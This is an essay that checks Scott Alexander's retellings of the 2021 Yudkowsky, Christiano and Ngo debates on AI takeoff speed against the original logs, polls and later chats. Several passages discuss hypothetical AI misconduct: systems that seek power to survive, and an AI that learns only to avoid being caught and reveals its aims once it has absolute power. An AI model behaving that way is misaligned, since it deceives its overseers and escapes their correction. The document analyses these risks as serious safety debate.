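Here are his main quotations in the order he gives them. The times come from the log that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) produced.

| What Alexander quotes | When and where the author wrote it | What the author was answering |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff | Essay, 24 February 2018 | Nobody; it states his thesis |
| Christiano on what chimpanzees evolved for | The same essay | Fast-takeoff arguments in general |
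| Yudkowsky on why chimpanzees are "nearly useless" | Chat, 14 September 2021, 18:38 | One sentence of the essay |
| Yudkowsky on minds a million times faster than ours | Paper, 2013 | The futurist Ray Kurzweil |
| Christiano on AI that is mediocre at self-improvement | Essay, 24 February 2018 | Fast-takeoff arguments in general |
| Yudkowsky on 0.999 and 1.001 | Chat, 14 September 2021, 20:54 | One sentence of the essay |
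| Gwern, Yudkowsky and Christiano on benchmarks | Readers' comments, from 22 November 2021 | Matthew Barnett and each other |

This order is fair where Yudkowsky replies to Christiano. Yudkowsky commented on the essay as he read it, and each comment appears in the log under the sentence it answers.

Yudkowsky was responding to an argument about chimpanzees that Christiano had already published, but Alexander's retelling misleadingly presents that argument as Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky. Alexander first describes Yudkowsky's example of chimpanzees and humans, and compares it with the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He then says that Christiano "admits this analogy is awkward for his position", and introduces Christiano's passage with "He answers". Christiano published that passage a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and more than three years before Yudkowsky wrote the comments that Alexander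 is summarizing. Ngo had also quoted it at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, where he was disappointed that "such an influential argument has received so little engagement".

The exchange about self-improvement is stranger. In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined asking Kurzweil whether minds running a million times as fast as ours would still need a year and a half to design their next computers. Alexander turns this into a question for Christiano, who "answers" from 2018, and Yudkowsky then objects from 2021. (Alexander also slips in the arithmetic. He gives the new design time as 0.000015 years, or about eight minutes, but a millionth of 18 months is 47 seconds.)

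Christiano's passage doesn't answer the question about Kurzweil, because Christiano agreed that AI would make research much faster but argued that smaller accelerations would come first. Alexander obscures this when he describes a slow takeoff as a "gradual exponential curve". An exponential curve doubles at fixed intervals, so it can't meet Christiano's criterion, which requires the doubling time to shrink. Alexander illustrates the idea with a graph of British output, which he calls "just a nice smooth exponential curve". He came closer to Christiano's view in a later post, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, where he compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but nobody would want to ski down. He was reporting a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AIs to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value,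 to being able to do all of them.

The merged order makes the debate much easier to follow. Christiano's essay takes up nine separate arguments for a fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky's comments make little sense without it. Alexander concentrates on two of the nine, puts a claim next to each objection, and explains both. The merged order mainly disadvantages Christiano, because it presents sentences he wrote in 2018 as replies to criticisms from 2021.

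### The reply Alexander left out

The retelling also loses part of Yudkowsky's argument. Alexander quotes a longer passage from the essay and Yudkowsky's comment on chimpanzees, but the comment answers the one-sentence summary at the top of that part of the essay. Yudkowsky answered the longer passage in his next comment, where he argued that a few added genes had been enough to make an ape's brain so general.

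Alexander leaves out Yudkowsky's best answer. He says that Yudkowsky "sort of kind of grants Paul's point" and then refers to his own old paper. Alexander also says that Christiano persuaded him not to give the chimpanzees much weight as evidence. He may have been right to discount them, but his readers can't judge that without seeing Yudkowsky's answer.

Alexander adds his own calculation. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees correspond to about one year. He calls the comparison "forced", and it can give any speed, depending on the starting points chosen. A reader commenting under the log used the origin of life instead of the Cambrian, and *Homo erectus* instead of the common ancestor, and got about twelve days. Yudkowsky called the comment "a pretty good Eliezer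 model".

Elsewhere Alexander strengthens Christiano's case. Yudkowsky had complained that Christiano's essay never discusses particular examples of smooth progress, "because then you might see how those cases might not apply". Alexander notes that Christiano "doesn't give specifics", then supplies some from the blog Nintil and the researcher Katja Grace. These examples are useful to readers, but Alexander doesn't mention that Yudkowsky had objected to their absence.

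Alexander also writes that in a slow takeoff people will see what is coming and have time to get governments "on board". Yudkowsky had disputed this in his comments. He pointed to Covid, a fairly predictable emergency during which the FDA kept to its usual pace and rich countries stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves. He thought Christiano was imagining a world full of people who react as effective altruists would. Alexander presents the warning time as a consequence of a slow takeoff and doesn't mention Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone would use it.

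### Two hours of conversation in 400 words

Alexander calls everything up to this point "preliminaries", in which Yudkowsky and Christiano were "taking potshots at each other from a distance". But Yudkowsky typed his last comment on the essay at 21:31 on 14 September, and Christiano began replying in the same chat 44 minutes later, starting a two-hour argument.

Alexander finds the result "kind of disappointing" and gives it about 400 words, roughly a third of what he gives readers' comments about benchmarks. The sentences he puts in quotation marks here are his own paraphrases. He explains that Yudkowsky and Christiano were both "on their best behavior, by which I mean boring". But Christiano wondered whether Yudkowsky was "just saying kind of annoying stuff as a rhetorical flourish", and later called Yudkowsky's models "bonkers". Yudkowsky had ended his comments on the essay by writing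 that he had no energy left for calm arguments, only "despair that can be given voice".

Alexander was understandably disappointed that Yudkowsky and Christiano spent a long time on chip companies and failed to agree on a bet, but he hurried past the conversation and missed answers to questions he asks elsewhere in the post. On self-improvement, he asks, "What would Paul respond here?" and guesses that Christiano would say even very stupid AIs can help with AI research, as OpenAI's Codex helps programmers. Christiano had said much the same on 14 September. He expected "crappy coding assistants", then slightly better ones, and eventually AI that made the whole field twice as fast. He also had a direct reply to Yudkowsky's claim that mediocre self-improvers might come only a month before great ones. If some system could "go foom in a day", he said, an earlier one could have done it in a month,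 and that one would have arrived years before.

Alexander guesses that Yudkowsky might respond that no AI can do two-thirds of the work of AI research without being able to do all of it. Alexander counters that there must be laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need the professor for some of it. In the chat, however, Yudkowsky had rejected the idea of measuring the speed of AI research at all. He asked whether Christiano's forecast would fail if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant overall output with the real bottlenecks included, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers did hold everything back.

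A week later, in the session with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky gave a better reason to doubt that an AI able to do part of a job is worth part of the wages. He compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is "economically almost worthless". Christiano thought GPT-3 had few uses mainly because it was still dumb. Alexander's interns can hand the hard parts to the professor, but a car can't always hand control to a driver in time. Alexander doesn't discuss whether AI research is more like the interns' work or more like driving.

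Alexander also says that Yudkowsky was "mildly skeptical" that trillions of dollars would go into AI, though Yudkowsky had called such spending "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Alexander is probably right that this disagreement wasn't the crux, but the log contains a better candidate. Shortly before midnight, Yudkowsky said that the AI that ended the world might be the first to improve with more computing power, the first to reach "the real core of generality", or the first to pass a neutron multiplication factor of one. Christiano replied that this was "the real disagreement". Alexander says they spent most of the chat looking for where their ideas diverged, but he doesn't mention that they found a likely place.

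### What he left out of the later sessions

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued on several more days that month, but Alexander doesn't quote from those sessions. He therefore leaves out Cotra's questions about how long an AI would need to "foom", Christiano's concession that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend in Go, and how much money each man would have counted as evidence. He also omits three other points that bear directly on arguments he does retell.

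On 20 September, share prices were falling because of trouble at the Chinese property company Evergrande. Yudkowsky, who had been reading about the company for several weeks, asked why anyone should expect wise investors to smooth out the arrival of AI when traders in ordinary shares, a far easier market to enter, had reacted so late. Christiano replied that the market had drifted down 2.5% over two weeks and then fallen 1.5% between Friday and Tuesday, and he invited readers to "draw whatever lesson" they wanted. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger price swings closer to Evergrande itself. The example shows that markets can react late, but a 1.5% fall is a poor model for a catastrophe caused by AI.

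The next day, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the atomic bomb. In the retelling, the bomb is Yudkowsky's example of something that either exists or doesn't, with no "slightly worse nuke" to give warning. In the original conversation, Yudkowsky suggested that a suitable graph could make even nuclear weapons look like business as usual. Christiano replied that the bomb fit Yudkowsky's view better than almost any other technology, but was still less extreme than what Yudkowsky expected from AI. He said that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that the bomb needed a few more years and tens of billions more before it significantly increased the destruction a dollar could buy.

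The same session includes an attempt to escape what Alexander calls "reference class tennis", in which people hit analogies back and forth. He parodies it by arguing that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger. Christiano claimed to be doing something better than picking analogies, saying that people had looked at all the examples they could find and almost none resembled what Yudkowsky expected from AI. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs go looking for industries that have them. He also said he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different", and that he would not be so much more worried about it if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, so he can't rest much of his case on the Wright brothers.

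### Rising IQ and the company without a sales department

Alexander explains much of the debate with his own illustrations. For Yudkowsky's view, he imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Afterward, people find the right measure and see that progress had been steady.

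The numbers in Alexander's example are consistent. Less than a year and a half passes between the end of the first year he describes and the start of the second, and the AI takes seven months to go from an IQ of 70 to 130, a range that includes about 95% of people. The example also fits Yudkowsky's comment that there is always some step in a process that is "continuous on some level". But IQ ranks people against each other, so tripling it makes little sense, and the short crossing follows from the choice to triple. Christiano could also accept the curve and ask what companies would pay for a million copies of the AI when its IQ was 60. If they would pay a great deal, the economy changes before the dramatic year begins.

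To explain Christiano's view, Alexander imagines a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive starts one, sales jump from nearly zero to millions. On this view, evolution was like that company because it wasn't selecting for scientific ability. AI companies want useful AI, so they won't miss such an easy improvement.

This explains the 2018 passage better than Christiano did, but it also makes his case look easier than it is. Everyone knows what a sales department is, but Yudkowsky worries about an improvement that nobody has thought of yet, which people can't find just by wanting it badly. In the chat, his example was an AI that starts working only after somebody tells its makers about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano said this would happen "all the time" to individual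 projects, but not to the leading ones, which had already made the easy improvements. Alexander has him conclude that there "won't be any" sudden releases of neglected ability. In his essay, Christiano claims only that steady progress in usefulness is much more likely, and in the chat he had granted an exception.

### Elon Musk and the neutrons

Alexander says he "got a bit confused" by Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reaction, since nothing in an AI corresponds to the decay of neutrons. He instead imagines that Elon Musk becomes immortal and swaps his brain for a computer he can tinker with. Musk takes a year to find his first improvement, which raises his IQ by one point. The second might take longer, because he has already found the easiest one, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. Alexander says an intelligence explosion requires the effect of being smarter to be the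 stronger one, and that this "makes more sense than talking about criticality".

But it is nearly the same distinction. Let r be the time each improvement takes divided by the time the previous one took. If the first takes a year, the first n improvements take

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) years

as long as r isn't exactly one. If r is below one, the total can never exceed 1 / (1 − r) years, however many improvements Musk makes. If r is one or more, the total grows without limit.

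| Each improvement takes | First 10 improvements | First 50 improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 16 years | 1,164 years |
| 0.1% longer | 10.0 years | 51 years |
| 0.1% less time | 10.0 years | 49 years |
| 10% less time | 6.5 years | 9.9 years |

The outcome depends on whether r is above or below one, just as a nuclear reaction depends on whether its multiplication factor is above or below one. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky used that factor to ask whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to reach, which is Alexander's question about Musk. Christiano's best reply applies again in the middle rows, because the two sides of the threshold look almost alike for decades.

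Alexander is right that a reaction below the threshold dies out, while an immortal Musk with r above one only slows down, because he keeps working whether or not he gets smarter. A reader of the log pointed out another problem with the reactor analogy. In a reactor, the number of neutrons grows, but the amount of uranium determines the multiplication factor. In an AI that improves itself, the ability that grows also determines how fast it improves next, so the factor could change along the way. The Musk story allows for that, which is a good reason to prefer it, though Alexander doesn't give this reason.

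Alexander then lists assumptions that he thinks lie behind Yudkowsky's confidence. One is that someone with an AI as clever as Musk today could make it twice as clever tomorrow by adding hardware. Alexander didn't need to guess at this one, because Yudkowsky wrote in his comments on the essay that once you have a working artificial brain, you can make one a hundred times as large by adding a hundred times as many chips.

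Alexander ends this part on Christiano's side. He says that if you have walked a thousand miles across a gentle slope, you need evidence before you believe in a huge cliff just out of sight, even if you have already passed three cliffs. That is a fair reply to someone who says the cliff is in the next mile, but Yudkowsky claimed that one lay ahead at a distance he didn't know. Three cliffs in a thousand miles are good evidence that there will be another within the next thousand. Yudkowsky still needs a reason to think it will be larger than the others.

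### Do smooth benchmarks predict anything that matters?

Alexander next turns to the comments under the published log. Matthew Barnett, who makes forecasts about AI, had posted a graph of language models' scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Researchers often report such scores as perplexity, which measures how surprised a model is by each next word:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln q(word))

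N is the number of words, and q is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

Alexander reports Barnett as saying that the GPT models "mostly just continued the pre-existing trend", but Barnett had written that GPT-3 was "indeed a discontinuity". He did not find it shocking, because ordinary progress would have reached the same score in a year or two. He also suggested that OpenAI had been good at marketing, though he later withdrew the word "marketing".

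Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made two objections. The first was that a trend continues only because people keep finding new methods as the old ones run out, so it is news when a trend continues. Alexander explains this well with the technology industry, where personal computers, smartphones and cryptocurrency each grew fast for a while and then slowed. He also recognizes that the objection doesn't count against Christiano, since a trend can depend on inventions and still be smooth.

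Gwern's second objection was that nobody knew which score would bring which ability. Alexander imagines an AI whose perplexity falls by one a year, and which goes from useless at 80 to able to take over the world at 79. He then asks when an AI will reach a perplexity of 0.62, which is impossible because the lowest possible perplexity is one, for a model that predicts every word with certainty. He seems to have confused perplexity with bits per character, the unit Gwern was using, but the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

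Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and called the gradualists' use of such graphs a "shell game". Christiano answered that he was happy to predict jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones. Alexander calls this "a kind of argument from incredulity", but it was a challenge. In the next lines, which Alexander doesn't quote, Christiano said he suspected that Yudkowsky couldn't predict anything quantitative. Yudkowsky replied that people want to know when humans will land on the moon, not whether brain sizes stayed on trend for a million years, though he admitted that such milestones are hard to define in advance. Alexander leaves out this reply and ends the exchange with Christiano's answer.

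Alexander also leaves out most of Barnett's defense. Barnett said he would be surprised if many concrete abilities jumped while perplexity changed smoothly, though he allowed that arithmetic might. He found it "a bit suspicious" that the smooth quantity was always easy to measure while the jumpy one was hard to measure. Another reader, Edouard Harris, replied that researchers can easily measure arithmetic. He thought such abilities improve along a smooth curve if you look closely enough, but that each new model is so much larger than the last that it can skip half the curve.

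Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter called RomanS cited early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 language tasks. The results suggested that average scores rose slowly until models had about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and much faster after that. Lukas Finnveden suggested a more mundane explanation, that contributors had probably submitted tasks that small models couldn't do and large ones were starting to manage, which would make the average rise faster at about that size.

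Gwern and Yudkowsky were right that a smooth perplexity curve can't be used to predict when an AI will be able to design a weapon. But if the curve can't be used to predict when an ability will arrive, it also can't be used to predict whether the ability will arrive suddenly. Their objection therefore removes a piece of evidence for Christiano's view but doesn't support Yudkowsky's.

### "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally"

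Alexander bases his verdict on two polls, though it sounds like a judgment on the arguments. "Absolutely" refers to which view people held, and "directionally" refers to how their views shifted.

The first poll is *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters estimate the chance that Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff will be met, which the poll states almost in his own words. Alexander reports that they gave this a 69% chance, down about 4% after the debate.

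Christiano does win on this poll. He had told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so he presumably put the chance of meeting his own criterion for a slow takeoff at about 67%, and the forecasters nearly agreed with him. They must have been at about 72% or 73% before the debate, so the fall that Alexander credits to Yudkowsky brought them closer to Christiano's estimate. Nothing shows that the debate caused the fall.

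The question is also an awkward way to compare the two men, because if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to receive points for a correct forecast. It isn't clear what the forecasters took the question to mean, either. On the same site, WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether any four-year doubling would happen before 2050. At one point, 92 forecasters put the probability of this at 43%, while 222 forecasters gave 57% for Christiano's criterion, that output will double in four years before it doubles in one. Metaculus is due to settle both questions at the start of 2050. Christiano's criterion can't be met by then without a four-year doubling, so its probability should not be higher than that of a four-year doubling. The two groups may simply have disagreed, but many forecasters were probably answering the different question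 of which kind of takeoff to expect if there is one.

Rafael Harth posted the second poll under the log. He asked readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky), before and after reading it. Alexander says that Harth "got similar results", with the median moving from 5 to 7. The direction is similar, but 5 is the middle of the scale, so the median reader began with no preference and finished on Yudkowsky's side. Judged by this poll alone, Yudkowsky would have won both absolutely and directionally.

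Harth's survey had only 35 responses, and the mean moved from 5.2 to 6.06, much less than the median. The survey reached only people who opened the third log in a long series and read the comments, and they presumably had to remember what they had thought beforehand. One wrote that the log was so confusing that they "haven't really updated at all". Another reader, Ben Pace, found the shift unsurprising because Christiano "made almost no arguments, and Eliezer made lots". In the log, Yudkowsky criticizes the essay at length, and Christiano then spends much of his time looking for a bet. The survey measures how people reacted to that log, which is different from measuring who was right.

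Alexander ends with another commenter, Raemon, who thought a gradual takeoff might be more frightening than a fast one. The world would keep changing, so nobody could plan a pivotal act years ahead, and "dumb, boring ML systems" might kill everyone before a superintelligence existed. Alexander concludes that people should prepare for both speeds, but he doesn't mention that Yudkowsky expected everyone to die at either speed.

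## Whether the participants recognized their positions, 2021 to 2023

Two months before Alexander's first retelling, Yudkowsky and Ngo corrected Rohin Shah's summary of the same dialogue. Shah had written it for the Alignment Newsletter, his weekly digest of research, and on 6 November 2021 he emailed them a draft and asked them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them. He remarked that a conversation is much harder to summarize accurately than a paper. This is the best-documented check of any summary of these debates, because MIRI later published the draft with the replies between its paragraphs, showing which phrases each man rejected.

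### What Yudkowsky and Ngo changed in Shah's summary

In a draft, Shah summarized Yudkowsky's argument that a pivotal act is needed and that any system able to plan one would be dangerous. Shah explained that training selects for such systems without constraining their aims, and that most aims would give them a reason to survive and seek power.

Shah had introduced this as Yudkowsky's "main argument", and Yudkowsky first objected to that label. He said that he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasized different points if asked other questions. Shah had emailed the draft at 7:06 that morning. It may have prompted the note that opens the first log by Ngo and Yudkowsky, stamped 8:32 the same morning, in which Yudkowsky asks readers not to call any of his ideas "main".

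Shah then asked what part the argument did play. He offered several possibilities, including that it was one of many independent reasons to expect doom and that Yudkowsky hardly thought about it. Shah said he would just write "His argument in this particular dialogue" if Yudkowsky couldn't say. The published version uses almost those words. This wording is more accurate, but readers can't tell from it how much of Yudkowsky's pessimism would remain if somebody refuted the argument.

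Shah had also written that people should expect a catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of an AI's plans. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't divide the problem that way, and that the sentence ruled out other possible solutions. He suggested "by default" instead. Shah asked whether he should also change his statement that training doesn't constrain goals, which seemed crucial to the argument, but the published emails contain no answer.

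Shah also described Yudkowsky as saying it was plausible, though unlikely, that narrow AI could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky answered that this was "just not plausible", because work powerful enough to save the world is dangerous however the AI does it. Shah had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles". Shah accepted that this still meant calling it a miracle. His description had therefore misstated Yudkowsky's view.

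Shah's draft explained that a plan could be dangerous even if no "agent" specifically wanted its goal. Yudkowsky called this idea confused and said he would never use it to restate his own opinion. If someone got stuck on the word "agent", he would tell them to stop using it and would try to talk without it. He also denied that an AI would be significantly safer if it only stated its plans rather than carrying them out. He argued that plans strong enough to save the world would be dangerous in human hands too, and that an AI with weaker plans would be no more useful than a rock.

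Ngo thanked Shah and said he would mainly change the term "narrow AI". He had meant all systems short of "literally world-destroying intelligence+agency", including oracle AGIs, which he wouldn't call narrow. He pointed out that humans are general intelligences too, so not every general intelligence can destroy the world. He thought Shah should describe Yudkowsky as talking about a level of general intelligence that leads to destruction, and Ngo as talking about what people could do with less general or less agentic systems.

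Ngo also rejected a reason Shah had given for thinking narrow AI was safe, which was that people would carry out its plans for saving the world but not its plans for destroying it. He thought plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI for things that could destroy the world.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether "not plausible" meant that Shah had summarized Ngo's position badly or that the position itself was wrong. Yudkowsky said he meant the position, and that he wouldn't judge for Ngo whether the summary was good. The emails end without either man approving a final text. The emails are good evidence of what the two would object to, but not that they accepted everything else.

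Ngo also corrected Yudkowsky's account of him. In the public discussion of their second log, Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was putting probability theory in the same category as Newton's theory of gravity, and asking it for bold predictions because he had been "raised to believe" that powerful theories make them. Ngo replied that he wanted predictions because they help him tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. He compared being told by Yudkowsky that consequentialism predicted something to being told by the investor George Soros that "reflexivity", Soros's theory of markets, predicted it.

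In the same reply, Ngo said he endorsed his previous comment more than his claims in the original debate. A retelling can therefore match the transcript but describe a position the speaker has since revised.

### Would the same corrections apply to Alexander?

Neither man is known to have gone through Alexander's January post line by line, as they did with Shah's draft. Any account of what they would have changed in it is therefore an inference, which assumes they had the same objections in January as in November.

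Ngo's objection to "narrow AI" applies most directly to Alexander's definition of a tool AI as one that does "one specific thing very well." Alexander presented Ngo as a defender of tool AI, but Ngo had told Shah that he meant a much wider range of systems. Ngo would have disputed the definition, but he would probably have accepted Alexander's examples, since his own write-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, also starts from chess.

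Ngo might also have disagreed with Alexander about which systems are dangerous. In the January post, Alexander treats agents as the really dangerous systems, and his "strong answer" to people who want to build only tools is that somebody else will build an agent. Ngo thought people could do terrible things with a narrow system too.

Yudkowsky's complaint about the word "agent" applies to the whole January post, because Alexander put the word in his title and organized the argument around it. He quotes Yudkowsky's warning against imagining "some bone-deep difference of agentiness" between a planner that solves hypothetical problems and a dangerous one, but a few paragraphs later he explains the danger by describing a malevolent agent "lurking inside" GPT-∞. This description makes the argument easier to remember, but it encourages the picture Yudkowsky warned against.

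The objection to "main argument" applies less clearly, since Alexander doesn't use that phrase in January, though he does guess what "Eliezer's fear" is. In April he goes further, writing that recursive self-improvement is where he thinks Yudkowsky "most wants to take the discussion". Yudkowsky had asked people not to make such guesses, but Alexander at least marks both with "I think".

Alexander is closer to the dialogue than Shah was on one point. Shah's draft includes an AI that states plans without carrying them out, but omits Ngo's refinement that the planner might consider only hypothetical situations. Alexander treats these as two separate safety features and reports that Yudkowsky was "very unimpressed" by the first and thought the second slightly better than nothing. Yudkowsky's email to Shah supports the first part of this report, but the second part makes him sound a little harsher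 than he was, since he had told Ngo that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous.

In its own short summary of the first log, MIRI describes Yudkowsky's argument in terms of "consequentialism", doesn't mention tool AI, and calls the danger "a strong default", much as Yudkowsky had asked Shah to do. Yudkowsky would probably have preferred this version to Alexander's. But the only other thing MIRI includes is Soares's comparison with a laser. It leaves out all of Ngo's arguments, so Ngo could hardly have recognized his position in the summary.

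MIRI's summary of the Christiano log is also more favorable to Yudkowsky. In it, Christiano argues that we "already essentially have AGI tech" and need only scale it up. Christiano did think larger versions of GPT-3 with minor changes could become generally intelligent, but his argument for a slow takeoff didn't depend on that. Alexander was right to begin with Christiano's forecast of economic growth instead.

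### What the debaters told Alexander

Before the January post appeared, Alexander asked Yudkowsky about the missing probabilities. Yudkowsky's answer, which Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten, was about how heavily to discount people's confidence in their plans. Yudkowsky could have given that answer without reading the post, so it isn't evidence that he recognized his position in it.

A conversation with Christiano did affect the April post. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he hadn't realized until they talked that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Alexander added that carrying "the gradualist torch" is "a relative position". This is the only known case of a debater correcting Alexander's picture of him before a retelling appeared. The correction was important because readers might otherwise have thought that Christiano ruled out the fast takeoff Yudkowsky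 expected.

The correction changed little else in the post. Alexander still sums up the dispute as "Paul thinks AI will progress gradually; Eliezer suddenly". He also guesses what Christiano would say about self-improvement, though he could presumably have asked him. Nothing in the post indicates that Christiano saw a draft, or that Alexander asked him about presenting passages from 2018 as answers to criticisms from 2021.

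Ngo apparently replied to the January post. MIRI linked to Alexander's review in its newsletter of 31 January 2022 and told readers to "See also Richard Ngo's reply". MIRI didn't say whether Ngo had corrected Alexander, agreed with him or continued the argument with Yudkowsky, so the link doesn't show whether Ngo thought the post was fair.

A month later, MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* linked to Alexander's post on biological anchors, again without praising or correcting it. In the same issue, MIRI invited readers to question Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah in an open session that week. Readers could have asked about the January retelling at the session, but the April one had not yet appeared.

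No reaction has turned up from Christiano, Soares or Bensinger to either retelling, or from Yudkowsky to being cast as the opponent of tool AI. The comment threads under the two posts are long, so a brief reply could easily go unnoticed. Even if there was none, that wouldn't mean they agreed. Yudkowsky sent Shah detailed objections because Shah had asked him to check a draft, and there is no sign that Alexander ever asked him to check one.

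### Lions, taxes and motivated reasoning

Yudkowsky explicitly agreed with one idea that Alexander took from the first dialogue, but it was about human psychology. About two weeks after the January retelling, in Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Alexander tried to explain why people so often believe what they want to be true.

Alexander concluded that some parts of the brain learn from pleasure and pain, while others, such as those that process vision, mostly don't. If you go to "Lion Country" and lions maul you, ordinary reinforcement learning should make your brain less inclined to make plans like that one. But if your visual cortex learned the same way, a lion would eventually eat you, because your visual cortex would stop recognizing lions after the sight of one ruined your day.

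He then suggested that modern problems may fall between the two. If the part of your brain that deals with taxes were entirely open to reinforcement, you could train yourself to believe you had already paid them. If it were only 5% open, you might learn not to check. Motivated reasoning would then come from working out what is true with machinery partly built to seek rewards.

The idea seems to come from a remark that Alexander had quoted in January. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that if a cat's visual cortex doesn't change when the cat fails to catch a mouse, the cortex isn't part of the process that makes the cat pursue mice. Alexander added the parts about taxes and self-deception. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the explanation was new to him, but he had the impression that Yudkowsky and the writer Roko Mijic had "both known it for ages".

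Readers who knew more about reinforcement learning soon found a mistake, and Alexander printed their corrections in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. A commenter called Fox pointed out that a learner compares actions given the situation it is in. In standard notation, Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s, and the learner needs only to find that

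Q(lion, run) > Q(lion, ignore it)

Running from a lion is unpleasant, but it is much better than ignoring one. A learner that follows this rule has no reason to stop seeing lions. Another commenter cited a brain region involved in vision that, as far as he could tell, is rewarded for noticing anything scary or exciting, so it would be rewarded for spotting the lion.

Alexander had a good answer to readers who said that our vision stays accurate because failing to see a lion is harmful in the long run. He imagined someone who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green arrow feels good, a red one feels bad, and misreading them has no later consequences. The owner still doesn't start seeing red arrows as green. Something other than long-term consequences must be protecting the visual cortex, though Alexander granted that it might not be the division he had proposed.

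### "I agreed with that post"

Alexander raised the theory with Yudkowsky in a long chat in 2022, published in January 2023. He linked to the post, said it built on something from an earlier dialogue, and added, "I'm not sure you endorse my interpretation of it". Yudkowsky answered, "I agreed with that post", and said this included the part where Alexander bet that Yudkowsky already knew it. He was loosely recalling what Alexander had written, but the detail suggests that he had read the post.

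This is the clearest known approval by any of the debaters of Alexander's use of the dialogues. But Alexander had asked whether Yudkowsky endorsed an interpretation, and Yudkowsky replied that he agreed with a post. He could have agreed with the post's idea without having meant it in the original conversation.

Alexander had just said that motivated reasoning might arise from general learning even if evolution had never adjusted anything to produce it. Yudkowsky added the qualification that motivated reasoning was "definitely built-in", though in a way that looked like the easiest thing to build from existing parts. His approval doesn't extend to the January retelling, and the published chat doesn't mention either retelling.

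### Evolution and childhood

Alexander and Yudkowsky began their chat with the example of a child whose parents punish him for stealing, and who might learn not to steal or only not to get caught. Alexander said he understood "a major strain" in Yudkowsky's thought to be that AIs will learn the second lesson and reveal this once they have absolute power. Yudkowsky's short answer was that this was right and that several other things would go wrong at the same time. He thus recognized the deceptive behavior in Alexander's January story about the chess program, but as one danger among several.

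Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't internalize morality as most children do. Yudkowsky compared children to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. Such an animal needs more inherited machinery than one that always grows thick fur, because it must also detect the cold and respond to it. Species without that machinery won't grow thicker fur when put in the cold. He thought punishment likewise produces a conscience in children only because evolution has already given them the machinery for one.

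He estimated how much information those parts could take up. The genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, or two bits. He assumed that 90% of it is junk and that a tenth of the rest describes the wiring of the brain:

3 billion × 2 bits = 750 megabytes

750 megabytes × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5 megabytes

By his figures, the brain has 100 trillion synapses, or more than 1.6 million for each bit of wiring instructions. Most of what an adult brain contains must therefore come from learning during life, guided by a fairly small set of inherited instructions.

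Alexander then asked whether an engineer could build an AI the size of a brain, with the "same structural parameters", give it the same experiences and get the same result. He expected the answer to be yes, perhaps by definition, but Yudkowsky thought it was obviously no. After rereading the exchange, Alexander decided that he had confused evolution's learning with a child's. The two happen at different times and by different methods, he said, whereas an AI's training does both in one step. Yudkowsky agreed that this would cause the confusion.

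Alexander's January retelling has the same confusion. He writes that evolution programmed us, to a first approximation, by getting us to increase the dopamine in part of our brains and then supplying more of it when we did useful things. This makes evolution sound as if it hands out rewards during a person's life, when it actually shaped the reward system that each person learns under.

Yudkowsky was also partly responsible for the misunderstanding. When he restated Alexander's question, he described training a brain-sized network by gradient descent on what a human sees, and left out the structural parameters. Alexander had also asked why people couldn't study how evolution gave us morality and copy the design. Yudkowsky replied that nothing anyone does with gradient descent would produce a mind with an evolved human's wiring and a childhood. That is a good reason to doubt that training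 would find the design, but it doesn't show that engineers who understood the design couldn't build it in before training. Alexander conceded more than he needed to, then dropped the subject.

### GPT-2 and the blender

After the break, Alexander asked about an AI that developers reward for achievements in the video game Minecraft, such as finding diamonds or killing dragons. He wondered whether it would single-mindedly pursue the next achievement or develop a humanlike jumble of drives for useful things like food and tools. Yudkowsky said the answer depended on whether the AI was a specialized game player or had general intelligence.

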